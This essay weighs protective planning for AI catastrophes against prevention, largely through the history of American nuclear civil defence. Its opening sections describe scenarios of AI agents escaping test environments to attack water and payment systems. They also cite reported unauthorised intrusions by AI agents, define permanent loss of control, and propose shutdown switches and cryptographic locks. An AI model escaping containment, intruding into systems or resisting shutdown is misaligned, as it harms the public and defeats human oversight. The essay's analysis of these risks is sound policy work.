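# Protective planning for AI catastrophes and its effect on prevention

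## What the dispute is about

Protective planning for AI catastrophes means preparing in advance to limit the damage if an AI system causes a disaster or helps people cause one. Governments, AI companies and researchers all now do some of it. Prevention aims instead to make such a disaster less likely to begin. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack shuts off a region's drinking water and card payments. Under a protective plan, the water utility would have clean copies of its control software and enough staff to run the pumps by hand, and shops would have a way to take money while the network is down. People would still have a difficult week. A preventive rule would have applied months earlier and stopped a developer from training or releasing the system behind the attack. The attack would then never have happened, so nobody would know how much harm the rule had prevented.

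Critics of protective planning say that it falsely reassures the public, draws effort away from prevention, or cannot protect anyone once prevention has failed. Its defenders answer that prevention is already failing in small ways. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, made "societal resilience" a fourth pillar of AI safety research because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that preventing harm was not enough by itself.

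The attack on water and payments resembles the scenarios the industry is planning for. Curi (2026) first reported this planning in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* summarises the scenarios as a major cyberattack on finance, the internet, electricity or water, which begins when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escape a test environment or when someone abuses a publicly available model. Several insiders told Axios that they expect a major incident within six to twelve months, but OpenAI's spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Much of this planning concerns public anger and how to brief Congress before angry legislators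 write a law, which may be prudent for the companies but would not restore the water supply.

Three days after the Axios story, the British government offered measures of both kinds. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) said that officials were planning how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and considering how to strengthen a bill that protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. He also told developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Named agencies are working on the response plans, while the part about release is advice. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the announcement placed no obligation on AI developers, and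 that even incident reporting was only under consideration.

### The four phases of emergency management

Emergency managers usually sort their work into prevention, preparedness, response and recovery, a scheme that began in the United States. *PPRR and AIIMS* (2022), an Australian article on bushfire management, traces it to 1978, and TechTarget credits *Comprehensive emergency management*, a guide the National Governors' Association released in 1979. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency published the guide. This Pentagon agency was then in charge of protecting American civilians in a nuclear war.

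Prevention covers whatever makes the emergency less likely to start. For AI, this means testing a model for dangerous abilities and holding it back if the results are bad. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known promise to do this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The pledge was voluntary, and eight of the twenty have not published the safety frameworks they promised with it.

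Preparedness also comes before the event, which is why people confuse it with prevention. *Mitigation and the Emergency Management Cycle*, by the American federal emergency agency FEMA, describes it as developing plans and systems in advance and testing them in exercises. Examples include a dedicated line between an AI developer and the government, and the water plant's backup. Neither by itself makes an attack less likely. Response is what people do in the first hours and days to save lives and stop the damage from spreading. For example, the developer cuts off access to the model, a data-centre operator suspends the hardware a runaway system depends on, and the utility disconnects the infected pump. Recovery takes longer. Engineers rebuild what the attack broke, and investigators work out how it happened, preferably through a no-blame inquiry (as Zhang and colleagues recommend), so that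 the people closest to the failure will talk.

Critics of the scheme have long pointed out that the phases overlap in practice. One district can be clearing up after a fire while the next is still waiting for it to arrive. The distinction that matters for this dispute is between prevention and everything after it, which can be called "protection". Protection covers preparedness, response, recovery, and resilience, which is a society's ability to keep working through a shock and to recover from it.

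Official labels don't reliably show which side of that line a measure falls on. Zhang and colleagues use "emergency preparedness" to mean measures that make a catastrophe less likely, and they say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. Chinese law encourages this usage because it combines prevention and preparedness in one of its four phases and makes monitoring and early warning a separate phase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, is also mostly prevention.

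"Mitigation" causes more confusion than any other word because its meaning varies between fields. Emergency managers use it for reducing the harm a hazard does, and often use it where others would say "prevention". *Phases of Emergency Management*, a page for residents of Le Sueur County, Minnesota, defines it to include both preventing emergencies and minimising their effects. One of its examples is buying flood insurance, which does not prevent floods. In climate policy, mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which is prevention, while protection is called adaptation. "More mitigation" could therefore mean closing coal plants to a climate ministry and raising the river wall to an emergency agency. AI companies use "mitigations" for the safeguards they put on a model. A newer FEMA scheme lists prevention, protection and mitigation separately, but this helps only within FEMA.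 "Protection" and "emission cuts" are safer terms because they are less likely to be misread.

Some of this confusion comes from the field's history with floods and earthquakes. *Prevention is no longer a useful term in emergency management*, an opinion piece by a member of the team that reviewed the response to the Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand, argues that the word is inappropriate for natural disasters. That seems right for earthquakes, because nobody can prevent one. But an AI system exists only because people decided to build it, and they could have decided not to.

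### Three separate claims

The case against protective planning contains three claims, and people who argue for one of them often slide into another.

The reassurance claim is that protective planning makes people feel safer than they are. Showing that people worry less is not enough to support it, because the planning may also have made them safer. If new backup pumps make a town less likely to lose its water, for example, residents are right to worry less about losing it.

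The displacement claim is that protective planning reduces the money, attention or political will that goes into prevention. Economists call this worry moral hazard, as when insured drivers take less care of their cars. The claim is about what voters, officials and companies choose to do, and it can be true of some of them but not others.

The futility claim is that, without prevention, a protective plan will not work when the catastrophe arrives. This claim does not depend on how planning affects people's feelings or budgets.

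Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a town's residents get a leaflet about the plan for their water supply, conclude that the government has AI under control, and stop worrying about dangers that the plan does not cover. The leaflet has falsely reassured them. But if parliament passes the same licensing law for AI developers that it would have passed without the plan, and the water comes back on time after an attack, the plan has neither displaced prevention nor been futile.

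If the government kept the plan secret, it would still work, but residents would feel no safer because they would not have heard of it. Suppose, however, that the government staffed the plan by moving twenty engineers out of the institute that tests AI models before release. The plan would then displace prevention work because engineers are scarce, even though it had not changed how safe anyone felt.

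Protective planning can also be futile without weakening prevention. A government might build shelters in case an AI system takes permanent control of the power grid, the factories and the weapons. The construction might alarm people so much that they demand a ban on such systems, which would help prevention. But if the ban came too late, the shelters would still save nobody.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Surveys can test whether a plan reassures people by comparing how dangerous AI seems to those who have seen the plan and those who have not. Behaviour is a useful check on surveys, since people do not always act on the fears they report.

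If protective planning displaces prevention, the effect should show up in budgets and in support for preventive policies. It is hard to establish because one has to know what would have happened without the plan. Spending on protection and prevention can rise together, even though prevention spending might have risen faster alone. Polo's complaint about the British announcement is consistent with displacement, but proving it would require showing that ministers would have put duties on developers if they had had no response plans to announce.

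There is a plausible mechanism by which protective planning could displace prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends investing in resilience partly because it is politically easier than pausing AI development and can begin at once. Someone who believes the displacement claim will find that alarming, because a government that has invested in resilience can say it has acted and put off a pause. Gruetzemacher would presumably reply that governments are putting off a pause anyway.

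Whether protective planning is futile depends on how fast the catastrophe moves, what it destroys, and whether anyone is left who can carry out the plan, so no survey or budget can settle the question.

### Recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes

In late July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted a pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,800 people. Public works crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in around 90 minutes, according to Noyes (2026), in *America’s Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*. The incident shows that recovery requires a working backup and people who know how to use it, though it was far too small to count as a catastrophe and Noyes gives no indication that AI carried out the attack.

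In a recoverable catastrophe, hundreds of cities might lose water and power for weeks and many people might die, but there would still be repair crews and a government to pay them. Even so, a city may not be ready to recover. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026) reports that remote and automated operation lets Concord run a treatment plant with less than half the staff it would need offline. This saves the city money on payroll, but an attack that disabled those systems would leave the plant badly short of staff.

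The futility claim is false as a general rule for disasters of this sort. FEMA cites an estimate that each dollar of federal grants for hazard mitigation (in the emergency manager's sense) can save up to six dollars. Prevention may still be a better use of money in a particular case, but that would not show that protection is worthless.

A catastrophe is unrecoverable if no one is left to repair the damage or the survivors lack the power to do so. Human extinction is the clearest example. The other example AI researchers discuss is permanent loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, a definition Gruetzemacher adopts. This can happen because a system deliberately works against the people trying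 to stop it. It can also happen by accident, as when many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise or when people depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer switch it off.

The definition is strict, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that other researchers use broader ones. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems without anyone's authorisation, but people did not permanently lose control of them.

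The word "or" in the definition matters most here, because it separates catastrophes where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it is impossible. Planning the response and recovery makes sense for the first kind. Gruetzemacher says the second kind requires no such plan, because a plan could not help by then. In some of those futures, people survive but permanently have no say in what happens to them. The futility claim is therefore very nearly true by definition for unrecoverable catastrophes, at least for anything done afterwards.

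Measures taken beforehand can move the border between recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes. Gruetzemacher proposes, among other things, physical switches with which people could always shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware locks on autonomous machines that open only with a human's cryptographic key. If these worked, an otherwise irreversible takeover would be ruinous but recoverable. Such a switch is hard to classify as protection or prevention, because it protects people from a rogue system that already exists and also prevents an unrecoverable catastrophe. Stocks of food and medicine have a similar indirect effect, because leaders are more willing to order a blackout if they know the population can survive it. These arguments rest on engineering principles, and nobody has tested the measures against a system much cleverer than the engineers. A power shutdown would also do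 enormous harm, and could disrupt the systems that keep billions of people alive, even in scenarios that count as recoverable.

### The usual comparisons

No AI catastrophe has happened, so both sides argue from older cases. They most often use nuclear civil defence, the state programmes of warnings, shelters, evacuation and household advice meant to protect civilians in a war. Its opponents made versions of all three claims, and nuclear war is the nearest thing to an unrecoverable man-made catastrophe that governments have seriously planned to survive. But Cold War planners could roughly estimate how many people a given shelter would save because physicists had measured blast and fallout, whereas no such measurements exist for loss of control over AI.

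The other common comparison is with climate adaptation, such as sea walls and plans for heatwaves. People have long worried that talk of adaptation weakens support for emission cuts, and researchers can test this version of the displacement claim by experiment. But past emissions have already warmed the planet, so some adaptation is necessary whatever governments decide now, whereas an AI system that nobody has trained yet cannot hurt anyone.

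That difference is shrinking. Developers have published many capable models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and they cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we cannot rely on prevention alone once the weights are public. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) drew the same lesson for Britain, arguing that capable models now circulate too openly for the country to isolate itself from them.

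## American civil defence from 1950 to 1963

In the 1950s the American government tried to teach the whole population how to survive a nuclear war. It sent exhibitions around the country, approved films for schoolchildren and held an annual exercise that simulated the destruction of dozens of cities by Soviet bombs. It spent very little on physical protection against blast or radiation. Historians still disagree about whether the programme was meant to save lives or to keep the public calm.

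### Panic and deterrence

Planners feared that panic might do as much damage as the bombs. In August 1953 Val Peterson, head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA), published an article in *Collier's* called "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?". The article, discussed in Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?*, included invented headlines about the destruction of Buffalo and a scene of frantic survivors blocking the roads that rescue teams needed. Novelists imagined similar scenes. The historian Ghamari-Tabrizi quotes Philip Wylie's description of city crowds swarming over stalled cars "like ants". Later research has found that this sort of panic is rare in disasters.

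Moderate fear was useful, however. According to *The Imaginary War*, a history by the philosopher Guy Oakes that *Exposed to Nuclear Energy* summarises, officials wanted "nuclear fear" without "nuclear terror". Training was supposed to turn terror into fear, because a frightened householder might sign up for a first-aid course, while a terrified one would run or give up.

The fullest statement of this outlook was Project East River, a study that the FCDA, the Pentagon and a White House planning board commissioned from a university think tank in 1951. Civil defence officials came to call its 1952 report their Bible. It warned that Americans underestimated the danger, but also that the size of the problem made people feel that nothing could help. Its remedy, as Oakes (1993) describes in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, was to divide a nuclear attack into phases, the phases into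 tasks, and the tasks into smaller tasks, until a trained volunteer could do each one. Wardens would organise the street, engineers would clear the rubble and a welfare service would feed the refugees. This approach is sensible for a flood but works less well when one attack can knock out all the services together, because the fire brigade needs water, the waterworks needs electricity, and both need staff who can get to work.

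The calm also had a strategic purpose. The United States hoped to deter the Soviet Union by threatening nuclear retaliation, and the threat was believable only if Americans would accept the risk of nuclear war. Oakes, in *Mobilizing for World War III*, points out the paradox that deterrence could succeed only if Soviet leaders thought America was prepared for it to fail. People might be more willing to support such a policy if they expected to come out of the cellar after a fortnight and rebuild than if they expected to die in the first hour. On this theory, protection helped prevention by reassuring people. The reassurance was deliberate, though critics of protective planning usually treat it as an unfortunate side effect.

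### What Congress would pay for

President Truman at first thought civil defence was a job for states and cities. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, North Korea invaded the South the following June, and Chinese troops entered the war in November. Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) in December 1950, and the Federal Civil Defense Act became law in January 1951. The Act left the main responsibility with the states and their cities. The federal government was to advise and train them and pay half the cost of supplies and equipment.

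*American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1986) describes how Congress cut the new agency's first budget request. The FCDA asked for $403 million, including $250 million to find, improve and build shelters in the most likely target cities. Congress granted $31.75 million. When the House Appropriations Committee asked where the $250 million figure came from, an official said that it seemed a good first start, and no one could say how many lives the money would save. Millard Caldwell, the agency's first head, made matters worse by saying that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion, a number he had made up on the spot. Opponents used it for years to argue that a few million dollars would be a waste. The FCDA asked for the same $250 million in each of the next two years, and Congress refused both times.

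Over Truman's three budgets, the Federal Civil Defense Administration requested about $1.5 billion and received about $150 million, unadjusted for inflation. Leading members of congressional committees told it to avoid "expensive things" such as shelters and stockpiles and to concentrate on training, planning and guidance. Much of what later looked like an obsession with public morale was therefore the part of the programme that remained after Congress cut shelter construction.

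### Duck and Cover and Operation Alert

The FCDA produced a great deal of advice, which cost little. In 1952 three convoys of lorries toured about seventy cities with films, models and photographs of an atomic attack, and 1.1 million people saw them. The advertising promised a show "that may save your life". The convoys were part of the Alert America campaign, which aimed to recruit between fifteen and twenty million volunteers.

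The best-known civil defence film of the period is *Duck and Cover* (1952), in which a cartoon turtle teaches children to drop and shield themselves when they see the flash. The advice was reasonable for the bombs the planners had studied, although later generations have found the film ridiculous. American investigators estimated that flash burns had caused 20 to 30 per cent of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that injuries from flying or falling debris and burning buildings had caused another 50 to 60 per cent. Getting under a desk might help a child a few miles from the explosion, though not one near its centre.

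Official advice about how large the bombs could get was much less defensible. History Hit's *Cold War Literature on Surviving an Atomic Attack is Stranger Than Science* quotes a government booklet that warned readers against "loose talk of imaginary weapons a hundred or a thousand times as powerful". In November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device with a yield of about 10.4 megatons, roughly 520 times that of a 20-kiloton atomic bomb, so anyone who relied on the booklet would have underestimated the danger.

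From 1954 the government also rehearsed its response to a nuclear attack, in exercises called Operation Alert. The first tested only officials, but the June 1955 exercise involved the public. Ninety-two cities were on the list of critical targets, and the imaginary toll was 8.2 million dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. Some 15,000 federal employees, including President Eisenhower and his Cabinet, left Washington for thirty-one secret sites. Reporters stayed in an office building in Richmond, Virginia, where all their news came from the White House. Broadcasters asked to show Eisenhower at work in his emergency headquarters because it would be "most reassuring to the American people".

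The 1956 civil defence exercise lasted a week and simulated hydrogen bomb attacks on fifty-two cities, using ninety-seven bombs. In Canton, Ohio, a hospital evacuated 270 mock patients, including Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts, in forty-five minutes. Wright City, Missouri, took in people playing refugees from St Louis and fed them stew and hot corn flakes. The head of the national trade union federation telegraphed Eisenhower to promise skilled workers for the areas hit in the simulation.

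Oakes thinks the press largely adopted the official view that Americans could manage a nuclear attack. However, one of the articles he cites, a *Time* report on the 1955 drill headlined "Civil Defense: Best Defense? Prayer", probably did little to reassure readers.

### Hydrogen bombs and fallout

By then the basic policy had changed once and would soon need to change again. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, and the American government released some information about its own. Peterson concluded that the cities could not be saved. He also had no money for shelters, so the FCDA would move people out before the bombs arrived.

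In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981) estimates its yield at 12 to 14 megatons. A bomb that explodes at ground level sucks up earth, makes it radioactive and drops it downwind as fallout. Planners had thought fallout was dangerous only close to the explosion, but Bravo's burned Japanese fishermen about 75 miles away and contaminated some 7,000 square miles. This meant that people who evacuated a target city in time could still die from radiation.

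The administration nonetheless kept evacuation as its main policy through 1954 and 1955. One plan had people dig trenches beside the highways as they fled and cover them with tarpaper when the warning came. Secrecy made the policy harder to improve. The FCDA understood the danger by the middle of 1954 and was changing its plans, but it could not tell the public, and the Atomic Energy Commission did not release the details until February 1955. Peterson complained to Congress that he had been unable to inform the state and city officials who were legally responsible for protecting people. For much of a year, the public had advice that the agency knew was out of date. This is one of the programme's clearest examples of false reassurance, and its immediate cause was secrecy about weapons.

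Fallout also gave shelters a new purpose. Few buildings could withstand a hydrogen bomb at close range, but a well-stocked basement a hundred miles away could keep out much of the radiation while it decayed. The FCDA reversed itself again and proposed a national shelter system costing $32 billion. In April 1957 Eisenhower appointed the Gaither committee, named after its chairman, to study the idea. The committee widened its task to all of national security and gave first priority to missiles, bombers and warning systems. It also recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters, which it said would "save nearly half the casualties" in a nuclear war. Congress granted civil defence about $600 million in total from fiscal year 1951 to 1961, roughly a fortieth of what the committee recommended for shelters.

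Eisenhower refused. He wanted a balanced budget and, according to Blanchard, feared that a large expansion of defence or civil defence would spoil his attempt to ease tensions with the Soviet Union. In a national plan soon afterwards, the federal government asked states and cities to create a shelter system, offering them advice but no money to build it.

### Was saving lives the real aim?

Eisenhower's private remarks are the strongest evidence for Oakes's account of the programme. After the 1955 drill he told his Cabinet that ordinary ways of running the country "will simply not work" after an attack like the one simulated. Survivors would have to live as though in one big regimented camp, he said, and millions would depend on soup kitchens. In January 1956 he read a study of a hypothetical war with the Soviet Union in which 65 per cent of Americans needed medical care and most of the injured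 got none. He noted in his diary that the size of the Soviet stockpile limited the damage more than American defences did. Even a month's warning made little difference. Yet the drills continued, as did the public promises that American life would resume much as before.

Oakes (1995), in *The Imaginary War*, argues that the real purpose of civil defence was to give Americans the moral resolve to face the Cold War, since officials knew that they could not protect the public. He calls the method emotion management, which he defines as a strategy for the "mobilization, administration, and control of emotional life" (quoted in *The Feeling American*). It fits this reading that the government paid to relocate its own essential staff but expected everyone else's families to protect themselves.

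The White House seems to have valued civil defence mainly for morale, while much of the FCDA wanted shelters. The FCDA asked for $250 million of shelter money three years running, then proposed a $32 billion system. It also wanted Congress to let it tell people more about fallout. An agency that only wanted to manage public feelings would have had no reason to do these things. The White House probably got its way because maintaining morale cost less than building shelters.

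Oakes also goes too far when he concludes that civil defence is impossible whenever it is necessary. He argues that emergency work needs roads, power and a functioning workforce, so nobody can carry out the plan if an attack destroys these, and nobody needs it if they survive. For example, he cites an official booklet that advised people to shower off radioactive contamination, which assumed that the waterworks would still be running. This objection is fair for a bombed city, but fallout can also land on a town whose waterworks are intact. Its residents would need shelter, and the town could still organise it.

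Eisenhower's remarks don't show that civil defence was futile. At the same Cabinet meeting he said the great problem would be how to mobilise "what is left of 165 million people", so he expected many of them to survive. His diary entry was about the defences of early 1956, in a fiscal year when Congress gave civil defence less than $70 million.

Scholars disagree in a similar way about the films. The historian Arnold Ringstad found that by the early 1960s they had dropped the jokes and the anti-communism and were giving people accurate, practical information. In *Mobilizing for World War III*, a review of Ringstad's article, Oakes disputes this by pointing to *Retrospect*, a television series from the same years. It treated fallout as a kind of household dust and assumed that the Soviet Union would bomb a single city, although the government's own strategists expected attacks on scores of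 them.

### Kennedy's shelters

In a message to Congress in May 1961, President Kennedy gave civil defence a more modest justification. He said that it could not deter an attack, and that a country with strong retaliatory forces did not need it as a deterrent. He described it instead as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident. He thus abandoned the theory that deterrence depended on civilians staying calm, and justified the programme by the lives it could save.

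In July, during the confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, Kennedy gave a speech on the danger of war that left it unclear what individuals should do. *From Activism to Apathy* calls the speech even more alarmist than his appeal in May. Unlike that appeal, it set off what officials in Washington called a shelter scare. People argued about whether a man could turn his neighbours away from the family shelter, by force if necessary. Kennedy disliked the debate and decided to say as little as possible about civil defence while continuing to fund it.

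The programme shifted from shelters in back gardens to shelters in public buildings. Officials surveyed existing basements and corridors, marked the suitable ones and began stocking them with food and water. By November 1963 they had found shelter spaces for 110 million people, in a country of about 190 million. Owners had agreed to the use of 70 million of these spaces, and 14 million of those had supplies.

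Congress funded this only while it was frightened. The table uses Yoshpe's figures, in millions of dollars. The middle columns are in the dollars of the time, and the last column shows the amount granted in 1977 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted | Granted, in 1977 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403.0 | 31.8 | 99 |
| 1952 | 535.0 | 75.3 | 227 |
| 1953 | 600.0 | 43.0 | 129 |
| 1957 | 123.2 | 93.6 | 243 |
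| 1958 | 130.0 | 39.3 | 101 |
| 1961 | 77.3 | 61.1 | 138 |
| 1962 (Kennedy's new office) | 207.6 | 207.6 | 580 |
| 1963 | 756.9 | 128.0 | 285 |
| 1964 | 346.9 | 111.6 | 241 |

The 1977 value for 1962 appears to include another $49.6 million that the new office took over from its predecessor. For 1951, Yoshpe's text implies $81 million but his table lists $99 million, so the conversions are approximate.

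By early 1962 the Berlin crisis had passed, and most of the money sought for the following year was not provided, including $495 million that required a new law and was chiefly meant to subsidise shelters in schools, hospitals and similar buildings. The Cuban missile crisis that October revived interest, and in September 1963 the House passed the necessary bill. But Albert Thomas, whose subcommittee controlled the funds, remained opposed. He often quoted a mayor of Hamburg's opinion that the best place to be in an air raid was outdoors, and he thought corner drugstores were an adequate medical stockpile. "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," he said. The bill then failed in the Senate.

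### What the public did

By 1960, according to *One Nation Underground*, overwhelming majorities of Americans had not prepared for nuclear war or even thought about preparing, although many expected another war within a generation. One reason was that they considered civil defence the government's job, even though the government had spent ten years telling them it was their own responsibility.

*Retrospect* found some exceptions. Mr and Mrs Brown of Topeka, Kansas, had spent seven days in their home shelter with eight children, and a farmer on the Great Plains had added an underground barn for four cattle and two horses. But only 53 per cent of American families owned their homes in 1960, so advice about building a shelter was of little use to the rest.

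Yoshpe summarises opinion research from several decades, including work by the sociologist Jiri Nehnevajsa at the University of Pittsburgh. A large majority favoured an adequate civil defence programme. The small minority who opposed it were unusually vocal and influential. People who did nothing gave reasons such as a sense of futility, unwillingness to think about the subject and confidence that the armed forces would stop the missiles.

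The surveys also found that people overestimated how much the government was doing, which supports the reassurance claim. But this belief may not have come from the drills and films. People may have assumed that any competent government would have taken care of protection. When people paid attention to civil defence, it often frightened them. *From Activism to Apathy* lists the sirens, school drills and survival films among the things that fed nuclear anxiety in these years. After ten years of official reassurance, people all over the country still felt unsafe enough during the Cuban crisis to ask their local civil defence directors where they could go and why nobody had done more.

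### The case against shelters, and the reply

Some Americans refused to take part in civil defence drills. During the 1955 drill in New York, police arrested Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement and a group of other pacifists for staying in the park outside City Hall instead of taking shelter. The protesters objected to rehearsing for a nuclear war as though people could hide from it. Larger crowds joined the protests in 1960 and 1961.

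Waskow (1961), in *Civil defense*, a pamphlet from a Quaker organisation, argued that shelters would make nuclear war more likely. He distinguished two military strategies. Supporters of "counter-force" wanted to aim at the enemy's missiles and bombers and thought a nuclear war could be kept limited. Supporters of a "stable deterrent" wanted each side to have weapons that could survive a first strike and to leave its own cities exposed, so that neither would dare to start a war. Waskow thought shelters suited the counter-force strategy. A president who believed his people could survive might risk war over Berlin when he would otherwise have negotiated. Each side would then fear that the other was about to strike, and would be tempted to strike first. Waskow thought disarmament talks could not make progress in such an atmosphere.

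He also doubted that shelters would save many lives. Firestorms and blocked streets would stop people from reaching them, and a shelter with food and air for 300 people could not take more. In a daytime attack most families would be apart, so parents would have to choose between staying inside and going to look for their children. Some scientists and members of Congress also doubted that people would have any real prospect of survival.

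The defenders replied that although many people would die, millions of others would be far enough from the explosions to survive if they stayed out of the fallout. Stewart Pittman, who ran Kennedy's programme, said the choice was between facing a crisis with a plan and turning away until the last moment. In early 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Congress that a shelter programme could save more lives per dollar than further spending on nuclear forces. Blanchard adds that every government study of civil defence published between 1945 and 1974 found that it could save tens of millions of lives. Both his account and the studies may be somewhat optimistic, because he was a civil defence specialist at FEMA and the government was assessing its own programme. The estimates also depended on how many bombs fell and where.

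Even by a sceptical estimate, however, civil defence could save many lives. In 1979 Bardyl Tirana, then the head of the federal civil defence agency, estimated that about 140 million Americans would die in a large nuclear war, and that thirty years of civil defence might add six to eight million survivors, mainly through advice about fallout. He was complaining about how little the country had achieved, but a programme that would save six million lives is not futile. The futility claim is still a good argument against promising people that life would go on as before.

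Waskow's warning about recklessness is harder to assess, because it concerns what a president would do in a crisis. He was right in principle that protection can weaken prevention if prevention depends on both sides being vulnerable. But the system the United States built was far too small to have this effect. Fourteen million stocked shelter places, with no protection against blast, would hardly have persuaded Kennedy that he could risk a war. A complete system might have weakened prevention, and the argument returned with the evacuation plans of the 1970s and 1980s.

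### Did civil defence displace arms control?

The dates give little support to the claim that protective planning displaces prevention. Kennedy asked for shelter funding in the summer of 1961, and that September he signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The following month the Senate approved the treaty and the House passed the shelter bill. Kennedy wanted both, but the shelter bill did not become law.

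Civil defence may even have helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty. People taught to fear fallout from a war were likely to ask about fallout from tests as well, and public unease about radiation had been growing since the Bravo test of 1954, which left Japanese fishermen with radiation burns. But the tests were alarming in themselves, and there is no good way to separate their effect from that of the shelter campaign.

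Money is a poor measure here, because a treaty costs little to negotiate. If shelters displaced arms control, they did so by using up political attention or by making the arms race seem tolerable. The 1963 test ban treaty does not disprove this, since it left underground testing legal and removed no warheads, and supporters of the displacement claim can argue that a more frightened public would have insisted on more. But they would have to explain how the civil defence programme reassured the public when most people ignored it and Congress was cutting it.

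In the clearest case of competition for money, spending on prevention limited spending on protection. Deterrence was the government's main method of prevention under Eisenhower, and the Pentagon's reliance on the threat of massive retaliation left little funding for civil defence. Many officers also looked down on shelters as a new Maginot Line.

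## Evacuation plans, British survival advice and the doctors' opposition, 1972 to 1989

To help prevent nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. Their treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites, with a hundred launchers at each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. The theory resembled the "stable deterrent" of Waskow's 1961 pamphlet, in which each side left its own cities exposed. *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, later criticised the treaty for giving up any nationwide missile defence of the population. The treaty did not restrict shelters or evacuation, however, and American planners were soon working out how to evacuate cities.

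### Moving 150 million people

Long-range missiles had made the evacuation plans of the 1950s useless, because a warhead could arrive about half an hour after launch. The new plan, crisis relocation, therefore required people to leave several days before any launch. *Nuclear Emergency Operations Planning for Evacuation of Urbanized Areas* (Sachs, 1973) gave the federal civil defence agency checklists for the city being evacuated, the area receiving the evacuees and the state supervising the move. President Carter committed the government to this kind of planning in 1978. The fullest description of the planning as it stood in 1982 is *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982), a hostile report by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group led by a retired admiral.

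The plan assumed that the president would see a war coming, perhaps because the Soviet Union had started to evacuate its cities. About 150 million Americans, two-thirds of the population, would then leave some 400 high-risk areas. These were the areas around 63 important military sites, and another 330 military or industrial installations and towns of 50,000 people or more. Most people would go by car to one of about 2,000 "host" areas, mainly small country towns at least fifty miles away. Police would direct traffic, and the government would redirect food supplies to the host areas. Some places would take three days to empty, and the big cities at least a week.

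The evacuees would need shelter from fallout. FEMA expected to find 1.5 million suitable buildings in the host areas, and crews would pile earth against the walls and on the roofs with bulldozers, shovels and buckets. Tens of millions of people would still have no shelter, so newspapers would print instructions for digging one and roofing it with small trees or doors. Three to five people could do this in six to eighteen hours. Evacuees were to bring their own tools and at least two weeks of food and water in the family car. Some four million essential workers would commute back into the target areas in two shifts to keep the most important industries running.

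The evacuation plans depended on the Soviet Union attacking at the right time. If it attacked too early, it would catch families on the road, with less protection than in their own basements. If it waited several weeks, the host towns would run short of supplies. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for Congress by its Office of Technology Assessment, warned that an attack during an evacuation might kill more people than if nobody had moved. According to the study, evacuation would be fairly easy in thinly populated regions but might prove impossible between Boston and Washington or between Sacramento and San Diego, where tens of millions of people had few places to go.

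The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that the evacuation might make a crisis worse. This objection is stronger than Waskow's worry about reckless presidents, because the plan required an alarming act at the most dangerous moment. An adversary who saw New York emptying might reasonably conclude that the Americans were about to strike.

Defenders of crisis relocation had a good answer to at least part of this, which was that people would leave anyway. Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, a study published by the US Army War College, doubted that expensive blast shelters were worth the money and did not think civil defence could make a nuclear war winnable. He still supported modest evacuation plans, because the government had a duty to reduce the chaos when frightened people took to the roads. Planners in Texas made the same case to The Texas Observer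 (1980). The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant supports them. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but well over 100,000 people went. This argument treats evacuation plans as traffic management, a much more modest claim than that the country can survive a nuclear war.

### How many people it might have saved

The Office of Technology Assessment compared three government agencies' estimates for a large Soviet attack on American military and economic targets. The table shows estimated deaths, in millions, during the first thirty days.

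| Protection | Defense Department | Civil defence agency | Arms control agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No civil defence | 155–165 | 122 | 105–131 |
| Existing shelters near home | 110–145 | 100 | 76–85 |
| Evacuation of the cities | 40–55 | 20 | – |

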